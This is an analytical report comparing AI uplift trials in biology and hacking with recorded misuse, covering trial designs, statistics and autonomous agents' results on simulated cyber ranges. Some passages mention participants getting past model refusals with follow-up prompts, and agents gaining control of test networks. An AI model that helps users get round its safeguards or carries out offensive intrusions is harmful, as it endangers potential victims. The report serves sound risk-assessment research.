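# Why laboratory findings on AI uplift and observed rates of AI misuse diverge

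## What uplift studies and misuse counts measure

AI uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have used. Researchers mostly study it for tasks that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, defrauding people or making biological weapons. The results matter for regulation and company policy. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, that laws in New York and California require companies to publish safety evaluations, and that the companies' own policies base risk thresholds on such evaluations.

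Outside the laboratory, security agencies, AI companies and journalists record cases in which somebody used AI to do harm, or tried to. These records often don't match the laboratory findings. Attacks sometimes stay rare even though studies find that AI helps attackers, and sometimes rise even though studies find that it doesn't.

In biology, AI models' test results look alarming, but almost no attacks have been recorded. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, and outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. It also cites a study that found the best models' scores on the test rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025. Yet examples of biological misuse have come mostly from research settings rather than the real world,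 according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The pattern is reversed in hacking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research institute RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift in completing a whole attack was mostly statistically insignificant. But by November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was describing "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

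### Testing the model and testing the person

The biology scores come from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do by itself. The simplest kind is a set of questions. A more elaborate kind has the model try to break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models on a 32-step attack against a corporate network and a 7-step attack against an industrial control system.

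Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaw in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The lower bound applies only to the test's own tasks, and how well those represent real ones is a separate question.

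In a human uplift study, researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. (Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement.) The results of the group without AI serve as the baseline, an estimate of what people could have done anyway using search engines, manuals, purchased tools or helpers. Every uplift figure is relative to a baseline, and baselines differ greatly between studies. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies, found that some control groups had only basic internet search while others had human experts or alternative software. The same model will show less uplift against the better-equipped control groups.

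The two methods can produce opposite results for the same task, because a person may not ask the model the right question or recognise the right answer. For this reason Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that studies include a third condition, in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's output. They also distinguish uplift studies from red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful content. A red-teaming exercise normally ends once the model produces that content, so it does not show whether anyone could have used it or found it with a search engine.

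AI companies sometimes use "uplift" in another sense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". Investigators judge this from the speed, scale and depth of a real attack, without a control group. An attacker who uses AI to finish a week's work in a day has received a great deal of uplift in this sense, but might show none in a trial that scored only whether people finished.

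### Relative and absolute uplift

Suppose 2 of 1,000 novices succeed at a difficult task without AI, and 6 of another 1,000 succeed with it. Relative uplift is the ratio of the two success rates, here 3, and absolute uplift is the difference between them, here 0.4 percentage points. AI triples the success rate, which in this case means one extra success per 250 novices. If AI raises the success rate on an easier task from 40 to 60 per cent, the ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 20 percentage points, so 1,000 attempts yield 200 extra successes instead of 4.

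Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, and they treat this as a warning that the model has enabled people to do a task they could not do at all without it. This is sensible to look out for, but the ratio is least stable in such cases. In a trial with 50 people in each group, one lucky success in the AI group gives an infinite ratio if nobody in the other group succeeds, but shows no uplift if one person does.

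Absolute uplift matters more for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. A gain of 0.4 percentage points is negligible over a hundred attempts but means 4,000 more successes over a million.

### Attempts, successes and losses

A misuse rate is the number of harmful uses of AI in a given period, but it means little unless the reader knows whether it measures attempts, successes or losses.

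Attempts show up best in provider logs, the records an AI company holds of what users asked its models to do, because the company can see a request whether or not the attack later works. Anthropic describes the cases it has published from its logs as the most notable and novel it has found rather than as typical misuse, so their number is not a rate. The five biological cases among them, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, concerned research that could have helped in developing weapons, so they count as attempts at most, not as attacks.

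Companies that respond to break-ins see the attacks that succeeded. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) draws on a survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October 2026, and many put the rise at between 30 and 100 per cent. Some compared October with the same period of 2025, while others compared it with the rest of 2026. The firms counted breaches of every kind, and AI is offered as the explanation for the increase, but they did not count how many breaches involved it.

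Financial losses can change independently of both uplift results and misuse counts. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That theft counts as one attack, but it could exceed all other losses that month combined.

Some records count attempted and completed attacks together. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, the newsletter writer Daniel Miessler (2026) explains that he built *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public ledger, to track attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 5 cases for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. These include completed thefts as well as attempts, such as one to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive with a cloned voice. According to its own description, the ledger reflects "what got noticed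 and written up", which may not match what happened.

### From a success rate to a reported incident

One chain of multiplication connects the laboratory to the record:

> reported incidents = people able to try × share who try × share who use AI × success rate × share detected × share recognised as AI-assisted × share published

Each share is a proportion of the cases that remain after the previous step. The share published, for instance, is a proportion of the successful attacks that somebody both detected and recognised as AI-assisted. If people try more than once a year, the second factor becomes attempts per person. Defined this way, the equation is true by arithmetic and predicts nothing by itself. But anyone who uses a trial to estimate the number of incidents, or uses incidents to infer what AI can do, has assumed something about all seven factors, usually without mentioning most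 of them.

An uplift study measures one of the seven factors, the success rate given an attempt, and compares it with a baseline. The experimenters fix the three factors before it. All participants are able to try, all of them do try because they signed up to, and random assignment determines who uses AI. The last three factors do not arise, because a trial does not involve evading investigators or attracting news coverage. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they measure the success rate of students or professionals, whose motives and resources differ. They also have to pick one route to the goal, and an expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed observed that finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on the others.

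When a misuse record counts attempts, it includes those that fail. The success rate, which uplift studies measure, can therefore affect the count only if better odds lead more people to try.

The baseline is missing from the identity too, and this matters more than it may seem to. The count of AI-assisted incidents depends on how often attackers succeed with AI. How often the same people would have succeeded without it makes no difference to the count, though it makes all the difference to the harm AI has added. Write *n* for the number of attempts, *a* for the share that use AI, *s₁* for the success rate with AI and *s₀* for the rate without. Then, if AI users would otherwise have succeeded as often as everyone else:

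> AI-assisted successes = n × a × s₁
>
> all successes = n × s₀ + n × a × (s₁ − s₀)

The difference *s₁* − *s₀* is the absolute uplift. If it is zero, the number of AI-assisted successes can still rise as more attackers adopt AI, but the total number of successes does not change. If AI also brings in people who would not otherwise have tried, *n* grows, and all of their successes add to the total.

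A hypothetical example shows how much the numbers can differ. Suppose 250,000 people are able to attempt some kind of attack and 2 per cent of them try in a given year, making 5,000 attempts. A fifth of the attempts use AI (1,000), and a tenth of those succeed (100), the same success rate as without AI. Victims detect half of the successful AI-assisted attacks (50), investigators recognise AI's part in 40 per cent of those (20), and half of the recognised cases are published. That leaves 10 reported AI incidents in a year with 500 successful attacks, with or without AI. The table shows the effect of changing some of these factors while holding the rest constant.

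| What changes | Share using AI | Success rate with AI | Share recognised | Reported incidents | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10 | 500 |
| Success doubles; half of AI users lose access | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10 | 550 |
| Success doubles; AI becomes harder to recognise | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10 | 600 |
| Success doubles; AI use spreads | 50% | 20% | 40% | 50 | 750 |
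| Success stays the same; AI use spreads and investigators look harder | 50% | 10% | 80% | 50 | 500 |

A trial would show AI doubling the success rate in each of the three middle rows. Published reports stay flat in two of those rows and rise fivefold in the other. In the third row, harm rises by a fifth but reports do not change. This could happen if attackers moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, so that no company log shows AI's part in the attack. In the last row, reports rise fivefold with no additional harm.

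The closest published precedent for this sort of calculation is a model in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which estimates deaths rather than published reports. It covers lone individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people of a given type by the share who could make the virus, the share of those who would avoid being caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the attack takes off, and the deaths if it does. He then supposes a trial in which AI enables a further 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI also helps with planning the attack. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and the 90 per cent range for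 the second figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

In the same model, the number of people able to carry out the work rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly able people are not specialists, and Righetti assumes that would-be attackers are rarer among them than among people with laboratory doctorates in biology. So when AI enables more people to do something, their average willingness to do it can change, and multiplying last year's number of attacks by the measured uplift will give the wrong answer.

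### Real and apparent gaps

A gap between laboratory findings and observed misuse is real when the laboratory result, combined with defensible values for the other factors, predicted more or less harm than occurred. At least one of the assumptions is then wrong and worth identifying. The gap is only apparent when the two numbers measure different things, because they can then both be correct.

By this test, much of the mismatch in biology is only apparent. A score on a virology question set is not one of the seven factors, so it cannot predict a number of attacks without estimates of those factors. Even a large uplift may predict very few attacks. On Righetti's higher estimate, about 99 years in 100 would pass without an epidemic of this kind. A high score also does not establish uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of novices doing virology-style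 laboratory work, found that those with AI were no more likely to complete the work than those with the internet.

RAND's hacking trial remains valid as a measurement of what people could do with the AI models of 2025, but it would have been a very poor forecast for 2026. By autumn 2026, attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which are software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of a network attack with little human direction. These frameworks are the subject of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). RAND's own Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues soon reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that newer agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

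Researchers and officials have proposed several explanations for such gaps, each involving different factors in the identity. AI may ease steps other than the bottleneck, the step that limits how much harm gets done, so that success in the attack as a whole hardly changes. Attackers may use AI for things they could already do by other means (substitution), which raises the share who use AI without raising harm. Safeguards, which include refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, may keep attackers from getting help a model could otherwise give. Attackers may take time to adopt a capability for routine use after it is first demonstrated, a delay called diffusion lag. Very few people may want to do the harm in question, in which case even a large uplift multiplies a number close to zero. Reporting may also be unreliable, because attacks go unnoticed, AI's part in them goes unrecognised,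 and the press and security firms write up AI cases more readily in some months than in others.

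## How much AI helped novices in biology trials

Laboratory findings on AI uplift in biology disagree with one another. Novices with AI do much better than novices without it at biology problems on a computer, but AI has made little measurable difference when novices have had to do the work by hand in a laboratory. Two studies from February 2026 show this contrast most clearly, because both compared AI with the ordinary internet and used models released by the summer of 2025.

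### Solving problems on a screen

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight test sets. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, spent two months on the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of these did a single long coding or design task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI. People working without AI could use the internet, with the AI features of search engines switched off. Those with AI could consult several leading models and compare their answers. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

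Novices answered about 5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and just over 17 per cent with it. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, but novices with AI still got more than four in five questions wrong. The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without AI. The share of right answers was about three and a half times as high with AI.

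Experts struggled with these questions too. Four of the test sets had scores from experts who used the internet without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, experts 22.2 and novices without AI 5.1. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 41.3, 31.0 and 10.4. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent against 25.3 for novices with AI. But experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

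The models usually did better alone than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle, since 89.6 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

AI made no clear difference on one test, a long virology design exercise. Novices scored 58.2 per cent without AI and 53.4 per cent with it, a gap small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suggest that this left participants with little to search for and mainly a paper to read. They acknowledge, though, that they accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of AI's advantage on the other tests came from finding information, and AI helps far less when someone already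 has the right paper.

The study has some weaknesses as a measure of what ordinary people can do. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts. A few participants also found the full text of questions from two of the public test sets online.

### Doing the work by hand

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of whether such gains carry over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, in which 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Four in five were undergraduates, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.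 The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, as well as email and chat services, so that they couldn't ask anyone for help that way.

The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so filtering cannot explain the result.

Together the tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The fifth was measuring a quantity of RNA. The organisers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find a method themselves and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they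 liked. Scientists judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
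| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing the virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

Every interval in the table includes zero. The best evidence that AI helped is in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference on the trial's one-sided test. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a single significant result weaker evidence. The AI group's lead in producing the virus may partly come from its lead in growing cells, because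 participants had to succeed at growing cells first.

AI users did get further even when they did not finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped at all, even slightly, was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. The results for the 21 steps are not independent, because a person who never starts a task fails every later step in it, so a lead at the first step tends to persist.

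Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than no benefit, but the data are consistent with both.

### What the trial could have missed

Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so luck could easily have changed which group did better. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have come out ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the order.

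Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Active Site planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that about 19 per cent of novices would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer finished. Given the actual completion rate without AI, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would mean about 12 per cent of AI users finishing. It had roughly a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17 per cent. With so low a completion rate without AI, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have 90 per cent power to detect a doubling.

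The results still rule out some effects. Absolute uplift could plausibly have been anywhere from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, or from 99 fewer to 69 more successes per 1,000 novices working under the same conditions. The interval for relative uplift runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Most forecasters had expected more novices to finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists while the trial's results were still secret. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with 30 and 40 per cent.

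The median forecast implied that AI would raise the share of novices who finished from 12% to 27%. That gain of 15 percentage points is more than twice the upper limit of the trial's interval, so the forecasters overestimated how many more novices would finish. They may still have been right that the share would rise 2.25-fold, which the trial does not exclude.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

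### Smaller studies and the wider pattern

Few other researchers have tested novices in a laboratory. In *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, to use the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. The participants had no laboratory experience and were asked to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the difference would have had to be very large to reach significance. If the groups had five people each, for example, four successes in one and one in the other could still easily be luck.

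*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also lists AISI's laboratory work among the earlier hands-on studies that were either very small or short. AISI reported in 2025 that AI models had become better than biologists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. It also found that models with tools such as web search could design workable protocols. Both findings concern the quality of the advice, and Active Site's trial remains the only sizeable attempt to measure how often novices can act on it.

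Most of the other trials have asked people to plan or answer questions. Of eleven comparisons of people with and without AI published by mid-2026, two found statistically significant gains, both in work done on a screen. One was the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the other was an Anthropic test of its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans. Many of the remaining trials were small, so their lack of significant results is weak evidence that AI did not help.

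*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes from Active Site's trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is a fair reading, but the two studies tested different people on different tasks. To isolate the effect of physical work, a trial would have to give the same novices a planning task and then have them carry out their plans.

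### Skill that is hard to write down

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Examples include keeping a sample free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Zhang and colleagues describe tacit knowledge, together with specialist expertise, as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. A chatbot that works mostly in text is badly suited to teaching it. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate hand technique.

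But the results across the tasks don't fit this explanation well. Growing cells was expected to depend most on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it, and it was the task in which AI seemed to help most. The AI group did slightly worse than the group without AI at assembling DNA, even though that task begins with a problem that a person can solve entirely on a computer.

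*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) re-examined the DNA task using the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 AI users who requested DNA pieces, only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that many people had requested the right pieces along with wrong ones and then used a wrong combination. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but chose the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded (41 per cent). The original count implied a success rate of only 21 per cent because it credited 56 people with requesting the right pieces, which made poor laboratory skill seem the obvious cause of the failures.

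The conversations also showed that the models had often given incorrect advice, so some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with a wrong answer. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, and the models' mistakes did not leave their users far behind the people who had only the internet, 14 of whom completed the task.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Active Site's results support part of this argument, since most novices learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But the same novices rarely managed to combine several basic skills. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a stock of materials, which an attacker might lack.

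Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a procedure for a laboratory robot and ran it, assembling DNA. In Active Site's trial, 77 people had access to AI, including models from the o4-mini family, and 65 of them failed at a task of the same general kind. The comparison is loose, because a novice working alone would need the robot and the ability to set it up.

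### Better users and newer models

Participants may not have got all the help the models could give. They had four hours of training in using AI before the trial and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

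If poor use of AI was the main problem, heavier users might be expected to do better. They did not clearly do better at growing cells. Each one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with an estimated 39 per cent increase in the odds of success, with an interval from a 29 per cent decrease to a 173 per cent increase. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and more success, but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial link. The best evidence that novices use AI poorly comes from the screen-based study, in which the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them.

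The effects of user skill and model quality are hard to separate, because a better model can interpret a worse question. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and they handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that newer models could produce more uplift. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models.

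The forecasters who had overestimated the 2025 result became more cautious after learning it. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of people with AI would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. They may have overcorrected. Newer models made RAND's hacking trial a poor guide within months, although software changes faster than laboratory work.

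Current models still have trouble deciding what to do next in an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked the agents to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge to choose better. But these were open research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, while Active Site's novices had the easier job of reproducing procedures that experts already know.

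### Novices or experts

Some researchers think that novices are the wrong people to test. People with biological training can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that those with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do. Trained people also have less left to learn, so if AI brings anyone to a dangerous level of skill, trained people may reach it first. A trial of novices would then detect the change late.

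Planning exercises provide a little evidence for this. In a 2024 OpenAI trial of GPT-4, AI raised the accuracy of 50 experts by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of 50 students by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's test, biologists with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for biologists with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. In Active Site's trial, prior biology experience did not noticeably change how much AI helped with growing cells, but the trial admitted only beginners, so it provides little evidence about trained people.

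The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them, as in Righetti's epidemic model, that even a small gain could matter. It is therefore a serious limitation that Active Site's trial could not rule out a gain of several percentage points.

Averages over novices can also hide how AI affects the most capable among them. Four people with AI and five without it succeeded at both assembling DNA and producing the virus. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have done both, so ability was concentrated in a few people. Across the whole trial, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at growing cells. A determined attacker may well resemble these few more than the average participant, but nine people are far too few to show whether AI helps people like them.

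No published randomised trial has tested AI at the bench with experienced biologists. The nearest evidence is about ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If so, the difference between how much AI helps on screen and at the bench is not limited to beginners.

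Trials of experts would be harder to run than Active Site's trial, which took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Righetti, who helped run that trial, gives some of the reasons in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students. Success is harder to define when the experts are attempting something new, because there is no established procedure to judge them against. The work also needs more supervision the closer it comes to a real weapon.

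## How much AI helped in hacking and fraud trials

In RAND's trial for AISI, AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a hacking attack. A person can carry out a whole attack from a keyboard, so if manual work were the only thing limiting AI uplift in biology, AI ought to help novices a great deal with hacking.

### RAND's hacking trial

Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people, from novices to the technically skilled, and gave half of them access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used these models as chatbots, so they got advice but had to carry it out themselves.

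The challenges were modelled on capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors show they have broken into a computer by retrieving hidden text. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Three chains of tasks each represented a complete attack. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates of uplift in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

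An 18-point gain would matter a good deal if it were real, because it would mean one extra success for every five or six novices given AI. But a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. If there were 40 novices in each group, and 40 per cent finished without AI and 58 per cent with it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +40 points. The evidence that novices gain more than skilled people is weaker still, because it rests on the difference between two uncertain estimates.

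Results on the harder chains show that the chatbots of 2025 could not get most people through a difficult attack in eight hours. They show little about how close people came, because a model that helped its users almost finish would score the same as one that didn't help at all.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every later step. Such help could lead more people to attempt attacks even if few finish.

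Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. Both ratios exclude participants who failed, which could bias them. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the ratio would understate how much time AI saves.

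In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at least once, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Active Site's biology trial used models without safety classifiers, whereas RAND's participants faced restrictions closer to those a criminal with an ordinary account would face. RAND's results may therefore understate how much the same models could have helped someone with unrestricted access.

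A contest whose results appeared in March 2026 suggested that skilled people gain the most from AI. Over three days and 36 challenges, the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that chooses to use them. These results may still be consistent with RAND's trial, because an easy attack leaves skilled people little room to improve, and a hard one may be out of a novice's reach even with help.

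### What AI agents can do alone

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. They used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung. But one model saved time and money by building on access that a different model had gained earlier.

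Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference from such simple instructions, but the researchers did not repeat the trial with novices.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks in its tests about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. AISI also estimates models' "time horizons", the length of tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. Under AISI's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time.

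In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, that AISI could not measure their limits precisely. Even these results are underestimates, because the tests capped how much text the models could process.

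A version of Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted attack route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models in its title had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had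 released in July, failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents were told to gain administrative control of research systems and given no further guidance. The agents formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

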